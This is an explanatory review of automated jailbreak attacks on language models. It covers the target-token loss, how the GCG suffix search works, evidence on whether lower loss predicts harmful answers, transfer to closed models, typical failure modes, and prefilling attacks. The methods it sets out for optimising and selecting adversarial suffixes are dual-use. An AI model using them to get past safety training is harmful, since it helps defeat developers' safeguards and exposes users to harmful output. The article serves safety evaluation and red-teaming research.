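# Optimisation loss and harmful output in adversarial attacks on language models

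## What is the target-token loss, and what is it meant to stand for?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also produced them by automated search, in which a program tries many small changes to a prompt, scores each version and keeps the best. In most of these attacks the score is the target-token loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with a chosen phrase such as "Sure, here is". But evaluators want to know whether the text after that phrase is harmful, which the loss does not measure. Developers and outside testers use these attacks to test how well safety training holds, so an error in the score can lead them to misjudge the model.

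### Next-token probabilities, refusals and the attacker

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with "So long and thanks for", where an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

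The next token can be picked in two ways. Greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Text Generation* as the simplest strategy, takes the most probable token at every step, so the example always continues with "all". Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the example continues with "all" in about 44 runs out of 100 and with "the" in about 33. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different answers.

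A chat assistant is a language model whose input contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), then the user's message, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there. Developers train it to follow instructions but to decline some of them, typically with a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." This training makes the first words of a refusal likely after a harmful request and the first words of a compliant answer unlikely.

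How likely a model is to comply depends on how the request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two requests for the same information about igniting pyrotechnics. It fully answered the technically phrased request and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training so that the reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A general answer that omits the dangerous detail can therefore get a good reward. Because a model trained this way can do more than comply or refuse, a friendly first sentence is weaker evidence of what follows.

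The attacks discussed here assume a white-box attacker, someone who has the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen has this access. The attacker can use the weights to compute the exact probability of any chosen text after any prompt, without having the model generate that text. They can also compute gradients, which show how a slight change in the input would raise or lower that probability.

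Attackers conventionally change only the prompt, not the model's weights. This makes the results relevant to ordinary users, who can only type prompts. The results can also apply to models whose weights are secret. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised prompts on small open models and found that they also worked on several commercial models of the time, though hardly ever on Claude 2.

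### The loss, with an example

The attacker first fixes a target string, the text the attack tries to make the model produce. Usually this is only the opening of a compliant answer. The attacker then appends an adversarial suffix to the harmful request, a string of tokens whose only job is to make the target more likely. The target-token loss is

L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

where p(target | request + suffix) is the probability that the model produces the whole target string directly after the prompt. The system prompt and the chat markers are part of the input too, but they stay fixed, and the formula leaves them out.

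A model gives probabilities for one token at a time, so the probability of a string is a product. Call the target's tokens t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. The probability of t₁ after the prompt, times the probability of t₂ after the prompt and t₁, and so on to the end, gives the probability of the string. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L = −[log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

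Each term in the loss is conditioned on the earlier target tokens, whether or not the model would have generated them. This is called teacher forcing.

Suppose the target is "Sure here is", without the comma, and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Target token | Probability, request alone | −log | Probability, request + suffix | −log |
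|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| "here", after "Sure" | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| "is", after "Sure here" | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole target | 0.00072 | 7.24 | 0.432 | 0.84 |

Without the suffix, the model would open this way about seven times in 10,000. "Here" still gets a probability of 0.8, because teacher forcing calculates that probability as if the model had already written "Sure". In this example, the suffix raises only the first token's probability, which lowers the loss from 7.24 to 0.84.

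A loss of 0.84 corresponds to a 43 per cent chance that sampling produces the opening. Greedy decoding produces it every time from the same prompt, because each of its tokens has a probability above one half and is therefore the most likely choice at its position. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce the target. Each doubling of the target's probability lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

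Papers define the loss slightly differently. *Claudini* (2026) writes it as a sum over the target's tokens and calls it the token-forcing loss, while *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens. For a fixed target, the division does not change which prompt has the lowest loss, but either figure can hide one very improbable token.

### How GCG searches

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the search method that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. It starts from a suffix of filler tokens and repeatedly applies the same step. Their experiments used a 20-token suffix and 500 steps per run.

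At each step, GCG has to find a good replacement for one token. Testing every token of the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions would take hundreds of thousands of model runs, so GCG first uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix to estimate the change in loss for every possible swap at once. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes small continuous changes, and a swap is a jump from one token to another. GCG uses it only to shortlist 256 promising tokens for each position.

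The program picks 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlist. It runs the model on each resulting prompt, computes the actual loss, and adopts the swap with the lowest value as the starting point for the next step. A full run scores about 256,000 candidate suffixes this way. At the end, GCG keeps the single suffix that had the lowest loss at any step, which *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes as the standard procedure.

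The model doesn't have to write an answer during this loop. The target string is known in advance, so the program can place it after the prompt and compute the probabilities of all its tokens in a single run. Generating a 500-token answer would take 500 steps, and doing so for every candidate would make the search far slower. In standard GCG, the attacker generates text only after the search ends. Liao and Sun, for instance, then let the model write up to 100 tokens by greedy decoding and check the result for harm. Until then, the search uses no information about what the model would write after the target.

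Zou and colleagues also built a version that searches for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds a new request only after the current suffix has succeeded on the earlier ones, so it occasionally checks for success. But it still chooses among candidate swaps by the loss alone.

GCG dates from 2023, but researchers still use both the method and its loss. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests it on three open models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Claudini* counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG and describes an experiment in which AI coding agents tried to design better ones. Each new algorithm's score was its average loss on a set of target strings, so the loss guided the design of the algorithms as well as the searches they ran.

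### Why an opening, and what it replaces

Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but rejected it for two reasons. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the attacker may pick one whose wording the model would hardly ever use. A complete answer is also specific to one request, and they wanted suffixes that work for many.

At the other extreme, the target could be the first token alone. Earlier work on models that take images as well as text had found that this was often enough. With text-only prompts, however, a suffix can make "Sure" a likely first word without making the model comply, for example by telling it to forget the request and tell a joke. The attack instead targets "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A harmful answer could be worded in countless ways, but this opening has a single wording that the attacker can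 write down without knowing any of the harmful content.

Zou and colleagues reasoned that if a prompt makes agreement the most likely opening, the model will probably go on to produce the harmful content requested. They reported that this happened in their experiments, and hand-written jailbreaks that told a model to start with "Sure" had exploited the same tendency. This link between the opening and the harm is an empirical regularity about particular models, and the formula for the loss does not include it.

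The quantity an attacker would minimise if computation were free is different. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call it the oracle objective. Take all the answers to a request that count as harmful and add up their probabilities:

P(harmful | prompt) = sum of p(answer | prompt) over all harmful answers

The oracle objective is the negative logarithm of this sum. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, arrive at the same sum differently, as the average harmfulness of the model's answers over indefinitely many samples.

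The sum has too many terms to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, and each would have to be classified as harmful or not. Sampling and judging a few answers gives an estimate, but a poor one at the start of an attack, when a safety-trained model refuses nearly every time. A small sample will then usually contain no harmful answers, which leaves the search with no basis for choosing between suffixes. The target-token loss has a useful value from the first step, even when the target's probability is one in a million.

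Zhu and colleagues point out what this convenience costs. The probability of an opening equals the total probability of all answers that begin with it, the harmful ones and the harmless ones together. Elementary probability makes the relation to the oracle objective explicit. With everything conditional on the prompt:

P(harmful) = P(opening) × P(harmful | opening) + P(no opening) × P(harmful | no opening)

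The target-token loss is −log P(opening), so it measures only how likely the model is to begin its answer with the opening. Suppose two suffixes each give the opening a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Once the model has written the opening, it goes on to write something harmful in 80 per cent of cases with the first suffix and 10 per cent with the second. The chance of a harmful answer that starts with the opening is therefore 0.72 with the first suffix and 0.09 with the second, but their losses are equal, so GCG has no basis for choosing the first.

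An answer can also be harmful without lowering the target-token loss. Zhu and colleagues observe that Llama 3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure", and a harmful answer that begins with "Here" does not lower the loss when the target begins with "Sure".

Geisler and colleagues call an attack objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, a term they take from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and other predictive models. The oracle objective is consistent by construction, at least for an attacker who can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The target-token loss would be consistent only if P(harmful | opening) stayed roughly the same from one prompt to the next and answers without the opening hardly mattered. Whether a given model meets these conditions has to be tested by experiment.

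### Judge and attack success rate

Any such experiment needs a way to identify and count harmful answers. A judge is the rule, classifier, language model or person that takes a request and an answer and returns 1 if the answer counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat every judge as a stand-in, often a highly imperfect one, for the criterion evaluators have in mind, such as an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks a stated policy.

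The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge marks at least one answer as a success within a stated number of attempts. With one prompt and one answer per request, it is the average of the judge's verdicts, the form used in *One Leak Away* (2025).

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the harmful request, and noted that deciding this may take human judgement. Tan and colleagues scored their two smaller models' answers in two ways, by searching for stock refusal phrases and by using GPT-4o as a judge, and got different success rates for the same attack.

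## Does a lower loss predict a harmful answer?

The claim that a lower loss predicts harm can mean that prompts with a lower loss succeed more often on average, that the prompt with the lowest loss in a search is the most effective one tried, or that lowering the loss makes the model's answers more harmful. Experiments support the claim about averages and contradict the claim about the single best prompt. The most detailed data suggest that optimisation makes a model refuse less often without making the answers it does give more harmful.

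Most of these experiments use open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and most include Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The samples are small, usually between 30 and 200 requests. With 100 requests, a success rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small differences between the rates below may be due to chance.

### Successful prompts have a lower loss on average

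*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik et al., 2025) describes an attack in which one language model writes readable prompts to attack another. In each round, the attacker model writes 16 prompts, and the program ranks them by their target-token loss on the model under attack. A second model reads ranked prompts and explains why some have a lower loss, and a third uses the explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. After 15 rounds, the search has produced 240 prompts for a single request.

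The attack was tested on 50 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge model, and every success was checked by hand. One of the models was Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist jailbreaks. Successful attempts both started and ended with a lower average loss than failed ones.

The lower starting point complicates the result. A model is probably more likely both to open with "Sure" and to answer in full when a request is mild. Lower loss would then correlate with success across requests even if lowering the loss for any one request had no effect. But Sabbaghi and colleagues also reversed the ranking, presenting the worst prompts as the best to the model that wrote the explanations. The success rate fell, which suggests that the ranking contains information about how to improve a prompt.

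Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compare GCG's success on the same requests after different numbers of optimisation steps. They used the first 100 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT, a judge model that scores answers from 0 to 1, scored it above 0.5. With one sampled answer per request, GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 22 per cent after 5 steps to 37 per cent after 250. Against Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 11 to 20 per cent. Against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers, the same kind of defence that Llama-3-8B-RR has, it rose only from 1 to 2 per cent.

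That defence also shows why the size of the loss is hard to interpret. On Llama-3-8B-RR the loss stayed far above its level on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, yet the readable prompts of Sabbaghi and colleagues succeeded on 44 per cent of requests. The successful answers didn't begin with the target string, and some opened with a refusal before complying. On R2D2, another model trained to resist attacks, the loss fell to zero and the attack succeeded every time. So an attacker can use the loss to compare prompts for the same model and request, but the same loss can mean very different chances of harm on two models. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that changes how the losses of different suffixes compare, because those comparisons steer the search.

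### The lowest-loss prompt is often not the best one

In 2024 Liao and Sun tested the suffixes that GCG normally discards in favour of the one with the lowest loss. They ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 30 requests from AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They saved every candidate suffix that the search scored, and counted an answer as harmful only if a keyword check and a classifier both flagged it.

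The lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20 per cent of the requests, or 6 of the 30. Trying every candidate and counting a request as soon as one worked raised the rate to 76.66 per cent, or 23 of the 30. So for 17 requests, the search had found at least one suffix that the judges counted as successful, but GCG had selected a lower-loss suffix that failed.

Much of the increase could come from the number of attempts alone. The 20 per cent figure is based on one suffix per request, while the higher figure is based on up to about 256,000 (1,000 steps with 256 candidates each). Over that many answers, even a judge that is rarely wrong will wrongly count some attempts as successes.

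Liao and Sun's counts allow a fairer comparison. For each request they could jailbreak, an average of 12,321 different candidates worked, about 5 per cent of the total. If we include the requests for which nothing worked, a random candidate would have succeeded about 4 per cent of the time. The lowest-loss suffix succeeded five times as often. On Vicuna-7B, which is much easier to jailbreak, a random candidate would have succeeded about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the lowest-loss suffix. These estimates are rough because they assume that the search never scored the same suffix twice.

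So the loss was a useful guide, even though Liao and Sun conclude that it is not a good reference for choosing a suffix. They acknowledge that a suffix with a lower loss is more likely to work. However, many of the random candidates came from early in the search, when the loss was still high. The comparison with them therefore shows that the loss can separate poor suffixes from decent ones, which is easier than finding the best of the decent ones.

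The benefit of extra attempts varied widely in the same work. On a harder set of 100 requests, 56 of which had resisted every candidate in an earlier run, trying 192,000 candidates per request raised success only from 1 to 16 per cent. Liao and Sun also searched for one suffix to use on all requests, saving only the lowest-loss suffix from each step. Trying 257 of these raised success on the same 100 requests from 39 to 94 per cent.

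In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the loss of adversarial suffixes with their success rates, giving each suffix the same number of attempts. They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 candidate suffixes every 25 steps, and tested each suffix on a set of requests, with one answer per request. The most successful suffix of the whole run did not have the lowest loss, and neither did the most successful of the last 50. For the last 50, this was true whether they measured success by searching for refusal phrases or by using the HarmBench judge.

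This is a demanding test. The candidates from one GCG step each differ from the same parent suffix by a single token, so their success rates may be similar. The most successful of 50 suffixes also leads partly by luck, so even a good predictor would often miss it. The plot is therefore better evidence against always choosing the suffix with the lowest loss than against using the loss at all.

Both papers attribute the failures largely to the start of the target string, where the first token can remain unlikely even when the loss over the whole string is low. When Zhou and colleagues gave the early tokens more weight and added a penalty for refusal phrases, the suffix with the lowest loss in the last batch was also the most successful.

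*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch between loss and success on LLaDA, a model that doesn't have to write its answer from left to right. In one example, the only prompt that worked had the third-highest loss of those listed. The loss also fluctuated from step to step on this model, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary language models.

### Exact production of the target string

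A prompt with a fairly low loss can fail because the model doesn't produce the target. Cases where the model did produce it can show how much this explains. In 2024 Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, changed how GCG computes its gradients to better predict the effect of swapping a token. For each attack they reported the match rate (the share of requests for which the model reproduces the target string exactly) and the success rate according to the HarmBench judge.

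The best attack in the study made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the exact target for 87 of the first 100 AdvBench requests, but the judge counted only 68 of the 100 answers as successes. At least 19 answers therefore contained exactly the text that the attack had optimised for and still failed, and the number is higher if some of the 68 successes didn't match the target. The test used one suffix per request and greedy decoding of 512 tokens.

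The table compares this attack with GCG at the same number of candidates per step. All figures are percentages of 100 requests.

| Model | GCG: match | GCG: success | Improved attack: match | Improved attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54 | 38 | 87 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73 | 74 | 94 | 93 |
| Phi3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 60 | 59 | 81 | 68 |

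On all four models, the attack with more matches also had more successes, which again supports the claim about averages. But the number of extra successes per extra match varied. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 33 more matches came with 30 more successes, while on Phi3-Mini, 21 more matches came with only 9 more successes. On Mistral, which most attacks jailbreak easily, the match rate and the success rate were almost equal. With plain GCG, Mistral had one more success than matches, so at least one harmful answer did not reproduce the target.

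Ranking attacks by match rate did not always give the same order as ranking them by success rate. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, GCG with its default 512 candidates per step had a match rate of 58 per cent and a success rate of 40 per cent. A version with only one of Li and colleagues' two gradient changes had a lower match rate, 52 per cent, but a higher success rate, 48 per cent. With 100 requests, differences of this size could be due to chance.

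### Fewer refusals, but no more harm in the remaining answers

An attack's success rate can rise because the model refuses less often, because its compliant answers become more harmful, or both. To tell these apart, Beyer and colleagues saved the prompt from each optimisation step, sampled many answers to it, and scored how harmful each answer was with StrongREJECT. The whole study covered five attacks on four models and generated more than 5 billion tokens.

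The scores from the GCG runs tended to form two or three clusters. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. These clusters persisted throughout the attack. Some highly harmful answers appeared early, when the search had barely changed the prompt. As the search continued, the main change was that the model refused less often, while the average score of its other answers changed little.

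For GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues plotted the two parts of the success rate separately. Since a harmful answer is never a refusal:

P(harmful) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful | no refusal)

Optimisation made the model less likely to refuse, but when the model did not refuse, its answer was no more likely to be highly harmful. This was checked with five cut-offs for harm, from 0.3 to 0.7.

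Optimisation can make an attack much more successful just by reducing refusals. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers are initially not refusals, and that 40 per cent of those are harmful. Then 4 per cent of all its answers are harmful. If optimisation raises the share of non-refusals to 60 per cent, and 40 per cent of them are still harmful, the overall share of harmful answers rises to 24 per cent, which is six times as high.

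Beyer and colleagues initially expected this pattern to come from the target-token loss, which ignores everything after the opening of the answer. But they found very similar curves for Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE-GCG attack, which uses a judge's verdicts on the model's answers. They couldn't explain this, so it isn't clear that the target-token loss causes the pattern.

A change in the mix of requests might contribute. Later in an attack, the answers that aren't refusals include answers to requests that the model refused at first. If the model answers those requests less fully, those answers would lower the average and could hide an increase in harm on the other requests.

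The study also compared each attack's later prompts with its first. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, consistently found better prompts as they went on. Much of the other attacks' success came from repeated attempts. Some had little room to improve. AutoDAN, for example, starts from a handwritten template that already worked well on two of the models.

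All four models were Llama or Gemma models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the plot that separates refusals from harm covers only one attack on one of them. The curves are plotted against the number of optimisation steps, not the loss. Because GCG lowers the loss as it runs, they give some evidence about whether a lower loss makes answers more harmful, but they don't directly compare high-loss and low-loss prompts.

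*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It tests 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, each optimised for a single request, on 741 requests, with a StrongREJECT classifier as the judge. One test prefilled the first words of the model's answer, so the suffix did not have to make that opening likely. Most of the GCG suffixes were still more successful than random ones. GCG had selected them only for making an opening likely, but they also made a harmful continuation more likely.

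Both findings can be true. A model can refuse even after a compliant opening, so a suffix that prevents this late refusal will increase success under prefilling. In the data of Beyer and colleagues, the same effect would probably appear as fewer refusals, even if the compliant answers were no more harmful.

### Loss on one model and success on another

When an attacker optimises a suffix on an open model (the source model) and then tries it on a closed model, the source model's loss has to predict the closed model's output.

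*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing such a suffix. The researchers used 20 HarmBench requests to find a single suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tested it with 200 requests on that model and seven others. They scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier and repeated each experiment three times. Plain GCG succeeded on 43.7 per cent of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on an average of 52.5 per cent on the other seven models.

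Xiao and colleagues' method replaces GCG's one long search with ten short ones, continues the four most promising suffixes, and then selects one suffix from all the results. When they selected the suffix by its average loss on the 20 training requests, it succeeded on an average of 57.0 per cent of requests across the seven other models. When they also considered how many training requests had a loss below a set threshold and how high the loss was on the hardest half, average success rose to 69.7 per cent, and success on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself rose from 55.0 to 78.7 per cent.

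Both rules select one suffix for testing, so extra attempts don't explain the difference, as they might in Liao and Sun's experiment. The better rule still uses only target-token losses from the source model. The problem is averaging those losses, because a suffix can get a low average by making the target almost certain on requests where it already succeeds, while still failing on harder ones.

Even with the better rule, the success rate varied widely between models. It was 93.2 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 80.5 per cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 56.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 7.2 per cent on Gemma-7B-It. The loss on the source model can't explain these differences, because it is the same whichever model the attacker tries next. Success on the source model didn't reliably predict success on other models either. I-GCG, a variant of GCG, succeeded less often than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat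 (29.8 per cent against 43.7 per cent), but the two had almost the same average success rate on the other models.

There are reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The prompt template explicitly tells the model to start with the target, so the suffix is only partly responsible for making that opening likely. An appendix repeats the comparison with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the source model and again finds an improvement, but according to the caption, the standard deviations are placeholders. Xiao and colleagues also warn that measurements on the source model may not predict success on a model with very different architecture or safety training.

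Sabbaghi and colleagues compared sending a single prompt with sending every prompt from their search. The single prompt had either jailbroken the source model or had the lowest loss on it. With Llama-2-7B as the source, the single prompt succeeded on 34 per cent of 50 requests against GPT-4o, while trying all the prompts succeeded on 94 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 4 and 10 per cent. As with the discarded GCG suffixes, the higher rates were measured with many more attempts, up to 240 per request. Using the average loss from three source models raised the success rate of trying all the prompts to 36 per cent against Claude, but lowered it slightly against GPT-4o, to 86 per cent.

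Trying more suffixes doesn't always help. When Liao and Sun optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tried them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix failed on all 100 requests, and so did each of the 88 suffixes saved from the search.

Measurements of a model's internal activations can also help predict which suffixes will work widely. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the refusal direction, a pattern in these activations associated with refusing. Harmful requests normally produce activations that align with this direction. The three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the alignment, while the three least successful hardly changed it. Suffixes that shifted the activations further also tended to work on more requests. Like the loss, these shifts can be computed before the model writes any of its answer.

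## What does the model write when a low-loss prompt fails?

When an attack fails, the model may refuse, agree and then stop, answer a different question, or write nonsense. The target-token loss reflects only some of these failures.

Suppose a user asks how to sneak into a cinema without paying, and the attacker's target string is "Sure, here is how to sneak into a cinema without paying". The table lists the main ways the attack can fail, roughly in the order a reader of the answer would notice them. All the answers are fictional.

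| Failure | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal from the first word | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Agreement, then refusal | "Sure, here is how to sneak into a cinema without paying. However, I can't help anyone avoid buying a ticket." |
| Agreement, then nothing | "Sure, here is how to sneak into a cinema without paying." The answer ends there. |
| Reinterpreted request | "Sure, here is how to sneak into a cinema without paying: enter a competition for free tickets." |
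| Unrelated answer | "Sure, here is a recipe for buttered popcorn." |
| Incoherent text | "Sure, here is how to row row );the cinema the" |

If the model agrees and then refuses, or agrees and then writes nothing more, the answer is incomplete because it has no substance. An answer that reinterprets the request is harder to spot because it can be long, fluent and detailed. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the model treats a request about planting a bomb on a plane as a gardening question and recommends good seeds and regular watering. In another, the model sets its guide inside a video game. In the extreme case, the answer is unrelated to the request.

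Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, call an answer pseudo-harmful if it repeats the target string but fails a check for harm. One example is code in which a function has a dangerous name but does something safe. An answer can also fail the check because the model adds safety disclaimers after the target. *TAO-Attack* reports that I-GCG, the GCG variant mentioned above, gets fewer refusals than GCG but still produces pseudo-harmful answers. The paper gives no counts of refusals or pseudo-harmful answers.

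### What the loss can rule out

If the loss summed over the target's tokens is below 0.69, the target has a probability above one half. With greedy decoding, the model must then write the whole target, so any refusal or other failure has to come after it. If the loss is averaged over the tokens, the threshold is much lower, at about 0.035 for a 20-token target. With sampling, the model may depart from the target even when the loss is below these thresholds.

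A high loss is harder to interpret, because the model might refuse or might comply in words other than the target. Even the first word the model writes may not show which it is doing. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that detects refusal from the first token, and reports that the method fails when a refusal and a harmful answer start with the same word. In one case, the model began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then gave a harmful answer.

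The loss can't distinguish incomplete answers or reinterpreted requests from harmful answers, because all of them can begin with the full target. Whether it can distinguish unrelated answers depends on the target. If the target is only "Sure", the model can write "Sure" and then change the subject without affecting the loss. If the target restates the request, as in the cinema example, the popcorn recipe departs from the target after "is", so a prompt that makes the recipe likely has a high loss on the later tokens. Incoherent text also affects the loss only if it starts before the target ends.

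Geisler and colleagues give an example from Gemma 1.1 7B, a Google model released in 2024. GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60 per cent, which corresponds to a summed loss below 0.51. By that measure the attack had nearly succeeded, but the model continued with harmless text, which they describe as almost mocking the attacker. They chose this case to introduce a new attack, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

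### How 800 GCG attacks failed

The best evidence on what the model writes when a low-loss prompt fails is a set of 800 GCG attacks whose results Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand in 2024. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench, leaving out topics such as child abuse. The target was always "Sure, here is" followed by the request.

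Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it agreed to the request and was complete, on-topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers and "unfaithful" answers. Unfaithful answers included those that reinterpreted the request, were unrelated to it, or were too vague or unrealistic to be useful. They used these labels to check automatic judges, which often wrongly classified incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes.

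About 90 per cent of the attacks failed on each of the four models, but the models' answers differed in ways that success rates don't show. Llama-2 gave unfaithful answers 24 per cent of the time and never gave incomplete ones. Most of its other answers were refusals. Gemma-2 rarely refused and almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the failures at different levels of final loss. Attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer direct refusals, as expected from the argument about greedy decoding. But incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80 per cent. The mix of models could explain part of the drop in refusals. If many of the low-loss attacks were on Gemma-2, which rarely refuses, refusals would fall with the loss even if a lower loss made no difference on any single model.

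Their main experiments compare suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens. The longer ones generally reached a lower loss, which allows a rough check within each model. The experiments used four GCG runs per request, greedy decoding of up to 512 tokens, and a Llama-3.1-70B judge instructed to look for complete and faithful answers. The judge agreed with human labels on whether an answer was harmful in 92 per cent of cases, but in only 86 per cent for Gemma-2. All figures are percentages of attacks.

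| Model | Suffix length | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 26.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40 | 16.4 | 37.3 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20 | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40 | 16.5 | 48.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
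| Gemma-2-9B-it | 20 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 40 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 73.7 |

On Llama-2, which mostly refuses, the longer suffixes cut refusals by about 23 percentage points. Successes rose by 13 points and unfaithful answers by nearly 10. Stronger optimisation therefore produced more harmful output on this model, although unfaithful answers, another kind of failure, replaced a large share of the lost refusals. On Llama-3, refusals fell by 8 points and successes rose by less than 4. The longer suffixes made little difference on the other two models, and Gemma-2 had few refusals to remove. Each row covers about 200 attacks on the same 50 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

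The failures shifted further when Zhu and colleagues let GCG write the entire 40-token prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. Direct refusals disappeared on Llama-2 and fell below 1 per cent on Gemma-2, but 58 per cent of Llama-2's answers and 82 per cent of Gemma-2's were now unfaithful. A plausible reason is that the prompt no longer has to contain the request in plain words, so the search can make the target likely without finding a prompt that conveys what the attacker wants. Success still rose to 42 per cent on Llama-2 and 47 per cent on Llama-3.1.

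Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that generates 200-token prompts, and it failed in the same ways as GCG. It is called AutoDAN but is different from the template-based attack of the same name discussed above. On Llama-3, it succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and its failures were split fairly evenly between direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers.

### Forcing the model to begin with the target

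An attack might fail because the search didn't lower the loss enough. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues prefilled the model's answer with the target string, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue.

Prefilling eliminated direct refusals on all four models but didn't produce many more successes than GCG. Most answers were still harmless because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained common. A better search for the same target could therefore have produced few more successes on these models, unless its prompts also changed what the model wrote after the target.

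Some prompts change what the model writes after a given opening. In the earlier test on Gemma2-2B-it, most GCG suffixes raised attack success even when the opening was prefilled. So what the model does after a prefilled opening can't show what it would do after an optimised suffix that made the same opening certain.

The rest of the prompt can greatly affect whether a forced opening leads to a harmful answer. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) prefilled the answers of several Claude models, with and without a handwritten prompt template. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 rated it 10 out of 10 for harm. With one attempt per request, prefilling alone succeeded on 36 per cent of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adding the template raised this to 100 per cent.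 Both conditions forced the same kind of opening, so the difference must come from the rest of the prompt.

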